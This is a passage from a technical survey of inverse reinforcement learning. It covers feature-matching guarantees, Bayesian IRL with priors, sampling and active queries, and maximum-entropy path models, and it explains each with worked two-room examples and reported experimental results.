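With $\mu_2 = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and equal scales, the apprentice achieves 99 per cent of the demonstrator's value. If the first feature should have counted 1,000 times as much relative to the second, the fraction is −9, which means the same apprentice does far worse than one that earned nothing.

This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. In the designer's units, the true weights in the second case are about 707 and 0.7. If the reward is scaled down until the weights qualify, the theorem applies and the apprentice loses no more than 0.01. But scaling down the reward also reduces the demonstrator's total value to 0.001, so a loss of 0.01 is ten times that total.

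As the example shows, a small distance between feature expectations means a small loss only if the designer has scaled the features roughly in line with their importance, and that importance is part of what the apprentice was supposed to learn from the demonstration. An exact match would be safe on any scale, because equal numbers stay equal when multiplied by the same factor. But in practice the apprentice works from a limited set of recordings and stops once the distance is within some positive $\varepsilon$.

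Neu and Szepesvári's own method compares actions rather than feature expectations. For any candidate reward, it computes the optimal Q-values and turns them into a softmax policy. It then measures the squared difference between that policy's action probabilities and the demonstrator's observed action frequencies, weighting each state by how often the demonstrator visited it, and adjusts the reward's parameters to reduce the difference. The reward serves to extend the policy to states the demonstrator rarely entered, where there is little behavior to copy directly.

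Reward ambiguity hinders this search because many parameter settings produce the same policy, and an ordinary gradient step depends on how the designer wrote the reward. Natural gradients avoid the problem by measuring a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. The step follows $G^{\dagger}\nabla J$, where $\nabla J$ is the ordinary gradient of the difference, $G$ is the matrix that converts small parameter changes into squared policy changes, and $G^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse of $G$ that ignores directions in which the policy does not change.

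In the two-room world, the softmax policy depends only on $x - y$. Raising both rewards by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged, so a natural-gradient step never does this, and $x + y$ keeps its initial value. Whether the demonstrator likes being in the rooms remains undetermined, but this ambiguity no longer slows the search. With small enough steps, changing the units of a feature does not change the sequence of policies.

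Neu and Szepesvári tested this on 10-by-10 grids with five randomly constructed features, using ten recordings of 100 steps each. They gave the algorithms the features that made up the true reward, then random linear combinations of them, and then versions with added noise of up to half a feature's maximum. These are the mean errors:

| Features supplied | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient | Max-margin |
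|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed by noise | 0.0163 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The second row is the most relevant to the objection. The true reward is still a weighted sum of the transformed features, so no information is lost, yet the max-margin error rises by about half while the natural gradient still performs well. With noisy features, the max-margin error is 15 times as large as the natural gradient's. These comparisons slightly favour the gradient method, because the error is the difference in action probabilities, which is exactly what that method minimises. Abbeel and Ng promise equal value, which a policy can achieve while taking different actions. However, Neu and Szepesvári scored the max-margin method by the best policy it found in 100 rounds, which favours that method. In their sailing problem, where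 one true weight is −100,000 and the others lie between −1 and −4, the gradient method again agreed with the demonstrator in more states than the max-margin method did.

Natural gradients help with the scale of the features, but a person still has to supply the features. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns the features from experience while it learns to match them. Like the projection method, it uses the difference between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the apprentice's as the direction of improvement, but it adjusts one policy continually instead of solving a new planning problem in every round. It can learn from a single recording that shows only states and no actions, and over ten simulated control tasks it scored 16 per cent higher on average than its competitors.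 The guarantee still applies only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. Jain and colleagues expect this to hold for a rich enough set of features but cannot ensure it.

### A different environment

The 2004 guarantee holds for every reward of the assumed form but only in one environment, because it compares the apprentice's and demonstrator's feature expectations under the same transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the apprentice's policy produces different feature expectations, and the recorded ones no longer describe what the demonstrator would do.

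*State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) gives an example with a simulated walking robot. A policy trained under normal gravity failed when the researchers halved the gravity. They then tried generative adversarial imitation learning, a later method that also tries to match where the demonstrator spends its time. An apprentice trained this way on recordings made under normal gravity learned to walk under normal gravity, but not under half gravity.

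An apprentice that learns a reward can do better, because it can use the reward to plan again. In a grid experiment in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022), the recovered costs produced an optimal policy after a change in the dynamics, while the policy that imitated the demonstrator failed. An apprentice trained by matching may have no such reward. For the two-room demonstrator that slips, the algorithm finished with weights that favour neither room, which would be no help in a new room. An apprentice also has little reason to collect the missing information. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can ask for more demonstrations. Once it knows which of two actions is better in a state, it may need no more information to act well there, even if it is still uncertain about the rewards behind the choice.

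Even a method that tries to recover the reward needs suitable demonstrations before that reward can be trusted in other environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from demonstrations transfers to any transition probabilities. These conditions require at least two demonstrators with the same reward in sufficiently different environments. With one demonstrator, the corresponding result covers only small changes to the environment where the demonstrator was observed.

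## Keeping a probability distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir keep all the candidate rewards and give each one a probability, which changes as the observer watches the demonstrator. They illustrate the need for this with a four-state world. In state $s_1$, the demonstrator's action leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ and $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in $s_1$ would explain the behaviour, because the demonstrator keeps returning there, but so would a high reward in $s_2$ or $s_3$. If an algorithm returned only one of these rewards, the observer would not learn from its output that the other two also explain the behaviour.

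### From prior to posterior

The method starts from a prior, $P(R)$, which states how plausible each reward is before the observer has seen any behaviour. It also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a demonstrator with reward $R$ would make the observed choices. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its total reward and that its policy does not change over time. Each choice follows the softmax rule with confidence $\alpha$, so the likelihood of the observed choices $O$ is the product

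$$P(O \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,b)}},$$

and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, which is proportional to $P(O \mid R)\,P(R)$. The observer does not need the demonstrator's full policy.

In the two-room world, the Q-value of heading for A is $(x - y)/2$ higher than that of heading for B. With $\alpha = 2$, the demonstrator therefore chooses A with probability

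$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-y)}}.$$

If the reward is zero everywhere, the demonstrator is equally likely to choose A or B, and four choices of A in a row have a likelihood of 1/16, or about 0.06. If $x - y = 2$, the demonstrator chooses A 88 per cent of the time, and the same four choices have a likelihood of 0.60. If one of the four choices is B, the best-fitting value of $x - y$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, which makes A three times as likely as B.

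Suppose the observer considers only three differences and thinks them equally likely at first. These are their probabilities after four choices:

| Choices of A, out of four | $x - y = -2$ | $x - y = 0$ | $x - y = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 43% | 56% |
| 2 | 13% | 74% | 13% |

The zero reward belongs to every solution set, but here behaviour can count as evidence for or against it. Five choices of A and five of B would make it about 77 times as likely as a reward difference of 2. These choices test only whether the demonstrator is indifferent between the rooms, since rewards of (5, 5) and (0, 0) predict the same behaviour. The test also assumes that an indifferent demonstrator chooses at random. One that always went to A out of habit would appear to have a strong preference for it.

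### Level and scale

The likelihood depends only on $x - y$, so the demonstration cannot show whether both rewards are high or both are low. If $x$ and $y$ have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance, the demonstration does not change the distribution of $x + y$.

This matters when the exit to a permanent state worth zero opens. Suppose the posterior mean of $x - y$ is 2. If the prior had a mean of 0 for each room, the expected rewards are (1, −1), and an apprentice in A stays. If the prior had a mean of −2 for each room, the expected rewards are (−1, −3), and the apprentice leaves. As with the margin methods, the modeller has decided in advance whether the apprentice stays, here by choosing the prior, but the posterior at least shows how uncertain $x$ still is.

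The observer also cannot separate the scale of the reward from $\alpha$ using behavior alone. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, and halving $\alpha$ cancels the change, so a demonstrator with $\alpha = 4$ and $x - y = 1$ behaves exactly like one with $\alpha = 2$ and $x - y = 2$. The observer cannot tell a careful agent with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference. At the extreme, a demonstrator that goes to each room half the time may not care which room it is in, or it may care a great deal but choose at random.

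Ramachandran and Amir treat $\alpha$ as a known number, which fixes the scale by assumption. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) gives $\alpha$ a prior and estimates it together with the reward. But if the prior on rewards allows any scale, the data determine only the product of $\alpha$ and the reward, and the split between them depends on the priors. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are never negative and add up to 1. This separates the reward from $\alpha$, but in the two-room world it also sets $x + y$ to 1, which no demonstration could establish.

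### What the priors assert

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. The first four treat the reward of each state as independent of the others.

| Prior | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Every reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ is equally plausible |
| Gaussian | Rewards are probably near zero, and large ones are very unlikely |
| Laplace | Most rewards are close to zero, but a few may be large |
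| Beta | Each reward is probably near 0 or near $R_{\max}$ |
| Ising | The rewards of neighbouring states are related |

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" offers a uniform prior over a bounded range of rewards for an observer with no opinion, and suggests giving every real number equal weight if the observer does not want to set a bound. The unbounded version cannot work with the softmax likelihood. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the likelihood of any demonstration, so the total weight stays infinite and the posterior never becomes a probability distribution.

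The Beta prior is meant for planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones. However, the formula in the paper is symmetrical, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. A Beta distribution with more weight on low rewards would match the description better.

The Ising prior comes from a physical model of magnetism. It is

$$P(R) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')} R(s)R(s') - H\sum_s R(s)\Big),$$

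where the first sum covers pairs of neighbouring states, $J$ sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and $H$ shifts all the rewards up or down. With these signs, a negative $J$ makes neighbours alike. Ramachandran and Amir used this prior for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A state lists the agent's position and facts such as whether it has a key, and neighbouring states differ in one entry. Their rewards are often similar. Once the agent has picked up the treasure, for instance, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

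A prior can also come from data about other people. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska, 2000) estimates a distribution over utility functions from a database of people's partly recorded preferences. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) addresses the problem that asking someone for a complete utility function is often impractical when there are many possible outcomes.

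In 2001 Chajewska and colleagues combined a prior over utilities with observed decisions. They assume a strictly rational demonstrator acting in a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events with a utility at the end of each branch. Each observed choice must therefore have at least as high an expected utility as its alternatives. These conditions are linear inequalities, as in Ng and Russell's work, and the prior is used to select a likely utility function among those that satisfy them. The prior replaces the margin rule, but a single mistake by the demonstrator can still exclude its true utilities.

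Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf learn the prior and the individual rewards together. They assume that each demonstrator's reward comes from an unknown population distribution, so each demonstration also provides some information about the other demonstrators' rewards. In tests on random MDPs with 20 tasks, this approach did better than a model with one reward for everybody, which slowly got worse as demonstrations accumulated.

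### The missing denominator

Ramachandran and Amir print the posterior in a simpler form than the one above:

$$P(R \mid O) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,e^{\alpha E(O,R)}\,P(R), \qquad E(O,R) = \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i).$$

This formula treats the softmax denominators as part of a constant, $Z'$, but each one is a sum over actions that changes with the reward. The denominators therefore do not cancel when the sampling algorithm compares the probabilities of two rewards.

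Without the denominators, the formula favours high rewards whatever the demonstrator does. Raising both rooms' rewards by 1 raises every Q-value by 2. With $\alpha = 2$ and four observed choices, the exponent grows by $2 \times 4 \times 2 = 16$, so the printed formula makes the rewards (2, 1) about 8.9 million times as likely as (1, 0), although both imply the same behaviour. In the softmax rule, the denominators grow by the same factor as the numerators, so the two rewards remain equally likely.

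The error can reverse the conclusion about which room is better. Suppose the demonstrator is in A and stays there four times. The rewards (0.5, 1) make B the better room, while (0.5, −1) make A better. Under a uniform prior, the printed formula makes the first pair about 7 times as likely as the second, but restoring the denominators makes the second 22 times as likely as the first. The printed formula favors the first pair because a high reward in B also raises the value of staying in A, since the agent could go to B one step later. The softmax rule compares this value with the even higher value of going to B at once.

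Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the exponential term an "ad hoc choice" and "probably the weakest point in this approach". Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) corrected it without comment in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by writing the likelihood with its denominator, as do most later papers.

### Sampling rewards with PolicyWalk

Even with the right formula, calculating the posterior exactly is rarely possible. Ramachandran and Amir approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through the possibilities and spend time at each one in proportion to its probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid whose points are rewards, with one dimension for each state and a spacing of $\delta$:

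1. Start at a random reward and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring rewards at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the new reward. If some action is now better, update the policy, starting from the old one.
4. If the new reward is at least as probable as the current one, move there. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
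5. Repeat from step 2 many times, and average the rewards visited.

In the two-room world, suppose the demonstrator has chosen A four times, the prior is uniform and the grid spacing is 0.1. A step that raises $x - y$ from 0.5 to 0.6 makes those choices more likely, so the sampler always accepts it when it is proposed. The sampler accepts a proposed reverse step 86 per cent of the time.

Step 3 saves most of the computation needed to find an optimal policy from scratch at every point. Neighbouring rewards usually have the same optimal policy or similar ones. As long as the policy stays the same, the Q-values are linear functions of the reward and are quick to update.

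Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the sampler gets within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in on the order of $N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps for $N$ states. The proof uses the printed formula and requires rewards no larger than about $1/N$. They consider this requirement harmless because rescaling a reward does not change its optimal policy. Lopes and colleagues object that rescaling does change the likelihood, and so the posterior. In the two-room world with $\alpha = 2$, shrinking a difference of 2 to 0.2 lowers the probability that the demonstrator chooses A from 88 to 55 per cent. Without the limit on reward size, Lopes and colleagues estimate that the sampler needs roughly $N^6e^{2N}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples, which quickly becomes prohibitive as $N$ grows.

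Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also found that in practice the method's result depended mainly on the starting reward, which it improved only slightly but consistently.

### Acting on the average reward

An apprentice has to choose one policy even though many rewards remain possible. Ramachandran and Amir show that it can simply plan with the mean of the posterior. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value from state $s$ is a weighted sum of the rewards, $w(s,\pi)\cdot R$, where the weights are the discounted numbers of visits to each state. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

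$$E[V^\pi(s,R)] = w(s,\pi)\cdot E[R].$$

The right-hand side is the policy's value under the mean reward, so the optimal policy for the mean reward maximises it in every state. The apprentice's loss is $V^*(s,R) - V^\pi(s,R)$. Its first term does not depend on the apprentice's policy, so the policy that maximises the expected value also minimises the expected loss.

The theorem is stated for every norm, meaning every standard way of combining the losses in different states into one number, but the proof covers only their sum. Suppose two rewards are equally likely and the apprentice makes separate choices in two states. In the first state, one action loses 1 under the first reward only, and the other loses 1.1 under the second only. In the second state, the action that is better on average loses 1 under the second reward only. Planning with the mean reward selects the action that loses 1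 in the first state, so the apprentice's largest loss is 1 under either reward. With the other action, the largest loss would be 0 under the first reward and 1.1 under the second, which averages 0.55. An apprentice meant to minimize its largest loss in any state should therefore not rely on the mean reward.

### The Laplace theorem

Ramachandran and Amir also state that Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, provided the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. The paper omits the proof. The prior accounts for the programme's penalty on the sum of absolute rewards, because the logarithm of a Laplace prior is a constant minus a multiple of that sum. Neither version of the likelihood produces the rest of the objective, which is the sum of the gaps.

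The two-room world shows the difference. The observer sees the agent choose A once in each room, and $\alpha$ is again 2. The prior is a Laplace distribution cut off at $R_{\max}$, so within that range the log prior is a constant minus half the sum of the absolute rewards. The matching penalty in Ng and Russell's programme is $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Objective | Best rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's programme | $(R_{\max}, -R_{\max})$ |
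| Printed posterior | $(R_{\max}, R_{\max})$ |
| Posterior with the softmax denominator | any with $x - y = \ln 3$ and $x \ge 0 \ge y$ |

The printed posterior chooses a constant reward, which is the kind of answer Ng and Russell designed their programme to avoid. The corrected posterior stops at a moderate difference, because widening the gap adds little to the likelihood once the demonstrator is already very likely to choose A. (This row assumes that $R_{\max}$ is at least $\ln 3$.)

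The theorem holds only if the likelihood is proportional to the exponential of the summed gaps and the prior gives zero probability to rewards outside the solution set or beyond $R_{\max}$. These choices can legitimately describe a scoring rule, but the likelihood no longer comes from the softmax demonstrator.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), make this kind of substitution openly, replacing the likelihood with $e^{\beta f}$, where $f$ is any measure of how well a reward fits the behaviour. They show that several older algorithms then search for the most probable reward. For Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded behaviour, the prior is uniform and $f$ is the demonstrator's value minus the optimal value. With exact values, this difference is never positive and equals zero under the zero reward, so the zero reward is tied for most probable.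 For maximum margin planning, they use a Gaussian prior and leave out the loss. If the prior is centred on zero, the zero reward is then the single most probable reward, because the loss had excluded it.

### Mean or most probable reward

Choi and Kim mainly argue that an apprentice should use the most probable reward instead of the mean. The mean averages in infinitely many rewards that do not fit the behaviour, and it can itself fall outside the solution set.

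Their example is a chain of five states with rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the second returns to the first state. The first action is optimal in every state. The observer sees this, knows the three middle rewards, and has to estimate the first and last, which are both between 0 and 1. Even with a Gaussian prior centred on the true values, the optimal policy for the mean reward is wrong in the first state. With a uniform prior, it is wrong in the first two. The optimal policy for the most probable reward is correct under both priors.

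The limits on the possible rewards explain much of this. The last state's true reward is at the upper limit, so the mean can't be higher and is usually lower, while the first state's is near the lower limit, so the mean tends to be higher. The example is consistent with the theorem about the mean, which concerns the loss averaged over the posterior, not the loss under one particular reward. If the true reward were drawn at random from that posterior, the mean would be the better choice on average.

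Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on grids like Abbeel and Ng's, using ten trajectories of 50 steps each. The weights came from a Gaussian distribution. These are the distances from the true weights and the values lost, for two of the settings:

| Prior and estimate | Weight error, 36 weights | Value lost, 36 weights | Weight error, 64 weights | Value lost, 64 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
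| Uniform, mean | 3.27 | 1.38 | 3.78 | 0.35 |
| Uniform, most probable | 4.45 | 0.13 | 5.68 | 1.63 |
| Gaussian, mean | 0.86 | 2.21 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian, most probable | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

They conclude that the most probable reward was consistently better on both measures. This is true with the Gaussian prior, which matched how they had generated the weights. With the uniform prior, the most probable reward was farther from the true weights, and in the larger grid it also lost more value.

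Maximum margin planning had a weight error of only 0.85 in the first setting, but it lost 10.74 in value.

Their other test was a car race with 3,150 states and five features. One demonstrator valued reaching the goal at 1 and high speed on the track at 0.1. Both estimates of the value of speed were too high, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for the most probable reward. The demonstrator reached the goal in about 20 steps. The apprentice using the most probable reward took 25, and the one using the mean took 33 because it spent longer driving fast on the track.

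Finding the most probable reward also takes far fewer steps than sampling the whole posterior. Choi and Kim search for it with a gradient method and reuse earlier solutions whenever a new reward has the same optimal policy as an earlier one. The method can stop at a local peak, and a single peak doesn't show which other rewards remain plausible. Ramachandran and Amir expected posteriors in IRL to have several peaks.

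### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, with rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. One demonstrator learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and another maximised its reward over a limited number of steps. Neither followed the softmax rule, so the methods were tested on behaviour that departed from the assumptions of Ramachandran and Amir's method.

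With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true reward and also lost less value. The value result is more informative, because the size of Ng and Russell's rewards depends on the bound the modeller chooses. The comparison also favoured the Bayesian method in one respect, because Ng and Russell's programme assumes an optimal demonstrator and neither demonstrator here was optimal.

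For a 16-state MDP, they checked the posterior. They generated many rewards, kept those that led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and plotted their values for two states next to samples from the posterior. The two plots looked very similar. In the adventure games, the Ising prior gave clearly smaller reward errors than the uniform and Gaussian priors, which suggests that knowing how rewards relate to one another can help as much as knowing their likely size.

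### Asking where the posterior is uncertain

A posterior can also tell the observer which demonstration to ask for next. Lopes and colleagues let the learner name a state and ask the demonstrator what it would do there. Choosing the state with the most uncertain reward would not work well, because very different rewards can lead to the same action. Their algorithm instead looks for uncertainty about the policy:

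1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the policy for each.
2. For each action in each state, record how the probability of taking it varies across these policies.
3. Measure the spread by its entropy, which is zero when all the policies agree, and average over the actions in each state.
4. Ask about the state with the highest average, add the answer to the data, and start again.

Their simplest test has 21 positions on a line from −1 to 1, with the highest reward near 0.15. The learner knows that the reward is a quadratic function of position, but not where it peaks. It begins with the correct actions at the three positions nearest each end. In one run it then asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the peak roughly as if it were repeatedly halving the interval.

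On a 15-by-15 grid with one goal in an unknown place, a learner that chose which states to ask about needed only about a third as many demonstrated actions as one that asked about random states. On a 10-by-10 grid where every state had its own independent reward, choosing the questions gave no apparent advantage. With independent rewards, the learner can infer little from an answer in one state about what the demonstrator would do elsewhere. Lopes and colleagues expect more benefit from priors that connect the rewards of different states, such as the Ising prior.

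These questions reduce uncertainty about the policy but not the ambiguity that remains when the policy is fully known, such as the level of $x + y$ in the two-room world.

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the halving idea into an algorithm with a bound on the number of samples it needs. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also choose the demonstrations they expect to be most informative, because human demonstrations are costly.

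### Bayesian methods from 2024 to 2026

The main obstacle to using these methods on larger problems has been the cost of finding optimal Q-values for every candidate reward. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by working in the opposite direction. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and calculates the reward that would produce them:

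$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

Computing a reward from Q-values takes one step, whereas computing Q-values from a reward requires solving a planning problem. On a grid with 9 states, ValueWalk needed 0.20 seconds for each effectively independent sample, and PolicyWalk needed 0.86. With 144 states, ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds and PolicyWalk needed 246.

In a 3-by-3 grid, their posterior showed the ambiguity about the level of the rewards. The demonstrator headed for a corner that ended the episode and had a true reward of 10. The posterior included positive rewards for that corner but also slightly negative ones, because the demonstrator might have gone there to escape from worse places. The negative values occurred only together with negative rewards elsewhere, a connection that a single estimate would not have shown.

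*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL), by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), replaces sampling with a neural network that outputs an approximate distribution over Q-values. QVIRL models how the Q-values vary together, which is necessary because adding the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state leaves the likelihood unchanged. The Q-values can therefore be very uncertain even when the differences between them are well known.

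They tested the calibration of the uncertainty estimates on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. If the estimates are well calibrated, the true reward of a state should fall within a 90 per cent interval about 90 per cent of the time. It did so 90 per cent of the time for QVIRL, 89 per cent for ValueWalk, and only 52 per cent for AVRIL, a faster method from 2021 that keeps a single estimate of the Q-values. The demonstrators followed the softmax rule that the methods assume, so these figures do not show how accurate the intervals would be with human demonstrators.

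Results on the same grids show why an apprentice might use the full distribution over rewards rather than only its mean. With ValueWalk's posterior, planning for the mean reward gave an average return of 59.9 in the worst tenth of cases, where 100 is the optimal return under the true reward. Planning for those cases raised that average to 62.1 but lowered the average over the whole posterior from 112.1 to 107.7.

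QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from screen images, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that produces no distribution over rewards. In a simulated moon-landing task, QVIRL did substantially better when it chose where to request demonstrations than when the requests were random.

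*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses the prior to handle situations that demonstrations never cover. An expert who already knows where everything is doesn't need to search, so an apprentice without that knowledge cannot learn to search by copying the expert. The method puts a prior on the cost of exploring unobserved states and finds the best behaviour given the remaining uncertainty. How much the apprentice explores therefore depends partly on costs that the demonstrations provide no evidence about.

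## Maximum entropy as the least committed model of behaviour

Abbeel and Ng's method matches the demonstrator's feature totals, but many policies and mixtures of policies can do that, and each policy can be optimal under many rewards. Ziebart and colleagues raised both problems in 2008 and pointed out that earlier work offered no way to choose among the matching behaviours.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2008) uses the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes of a distribution are. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If several distributions fit the known facts, the principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add a preference that the facts do not support. Here the outcomes are whole paths through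 the environment, and the known facts are the demonstrator's average feature totals.

### From feature totals to path probabilities

Suppose the two-room demonstrator starts in B and makes two choices, with no discounting. The possible paths are AA, AB, BA and BB, named after the rooms it chooses. Over many recordings, it averages 1.5 visits to A and 0.5 to B. At least three distributions fit these averages:

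| Distribution | AA | AB | BA | BB | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one room and keeps to it | 75% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Always picks A first | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 56.25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 1.12 |

In the first row, the demonstrator never changes rooms after its first choice, and in the second, it never starts with B. The averages support neither claim. In the last row, the demonstrator picks A with probability 3/4 at each choice, regardless of its earlier choices.

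To derive this row in general, let $P(\zeta)$ be the probability of path $\zeta$, let $f_\zeta$ be its feature totals, and let $\tilde f$ be the demonstrator's averages. The task is to maximise the entropy $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ while keeping $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$. The standard technique gives each constraint a multiplier, which works like a price for violating it. With multipliers $\theta$ for the features and $\eta$ for the total probability, setting the derivative for each path to zero gives

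$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\zeta + \eta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \quad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

The multipliers act as reward weights, so $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely. In the example, AA is three times as likely as AB, so a visit to A must give $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) more reward than a visit to B.

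Finding the weights is ordinary maximum likelihood. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is $\theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta,$$

the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's. With zero weights, the model visits each room once on average. The demonstrator visits A half a time more and B half a time less, so the search raises A's weight and lowers B's until the totals match. When actions have certain outcomes, the likelihood has no false peaks to trap the search. Once the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies to the model.

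Under the maximum entropy model, a reward of zero everywhere predicts that all four paths are equally likely, so it no longer fits every demonstrator. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this to correct the common remark that a constant reward can explain any behaviour.

A demonstrator that never makes a mistake causes the opposite problem. If it visits A twice in every demonstration, no finite weights match its totals, and the search keeps widening the gap between the rooms' weights. Ziebart and colleagues suggest allowing for sampling error, so that the model's totals only have to be close to the recorded ones. This is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty on the weights. If each total may be off by 0.1, the fitted model averages 1.9 visits to A, and the gap is $\ln 19$, or about 2.9.

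### Two passes instead of a list of paths

An agent that makes 20 choices between two rooms has more than a million possible paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working with one number per state. The backward pass starts at the end and computes the summed weight of all the paths that continue from each state:

$$Z_{s,a} = e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}, \qquad P(a\mid s) = \frac{Z_{s,a}}{Z_s}.$$

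The forward pass then uses these action probabilities to compute how often the model visits each state. If $D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$, then

$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s').$$

Adding up $D_t(s)$ over all steps gives the expected visits, and therefore the feature totals that the gradient needs.

In the example, let A have reward $\ln 3$ and B have reward 0. The last room on a path has weight $e^{r}$, which is 3 for A and 1 for B. The room before it has weight $3\times(3+1) = 12$ if it is A and $1\times(3+1) = 4$ if it is B. The demonstrator therefore goes to A with probability $12/16 = 3/4$ at its first choice, and with probability $3/4$ from either room at its second. The forward pass gives a probability of 0.75 of being in A after each choice, for a total of 1.5 expected visits.

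If paths can be of any length, the sum over them may be infinite even when every reward is negative. Suppose two roads lead on from every junction. The number of paths then doubles with each block, so the sum is finite only if the reward for each block is below $-\ln 2$, about −0.69. If the reward is closer to zero, each longer path is still less likely than a short one, but there are so many longer paths that together they outweigh the short ones. For the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues restricted the sum to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which also made the computation much faster.

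### Three roads to the same place

The softmax rule in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method applies to single actions, while the maximum-entropy formula applies to whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference using a trip with three equally good routes. At the first fork, one road leads to route 3 and the other later splits into routes 1 and 2. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. Under the action-level rule, both roads at the fork look equally good, so route 3 gets 50 per cent and routes 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. The action-level probabilities can also change on the return trip, when the driver meets the forks in a different order.

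The action-level rule can make the worst route the most likely. If routes 1 and 2 are each better than route 3 by 0.5 and $\alpha = 1$, the driver takes the road towards them 62 per cent of the time and then chooses between them equally often, so each gets 31 per cent and route 3 gets 38 per cent. Maximum entropy gives 38 per cent to each of the better routes and 23 per cent to route 3.

A drawback of counting paths is that the maximum-entropy model's predictions depend on how finely the map divides the roads. If routes 1 and 2 differed only in which side of a traffic island they passed, a driver would probably think of them as one route, but the model would still assign them two thirds of the traffic.

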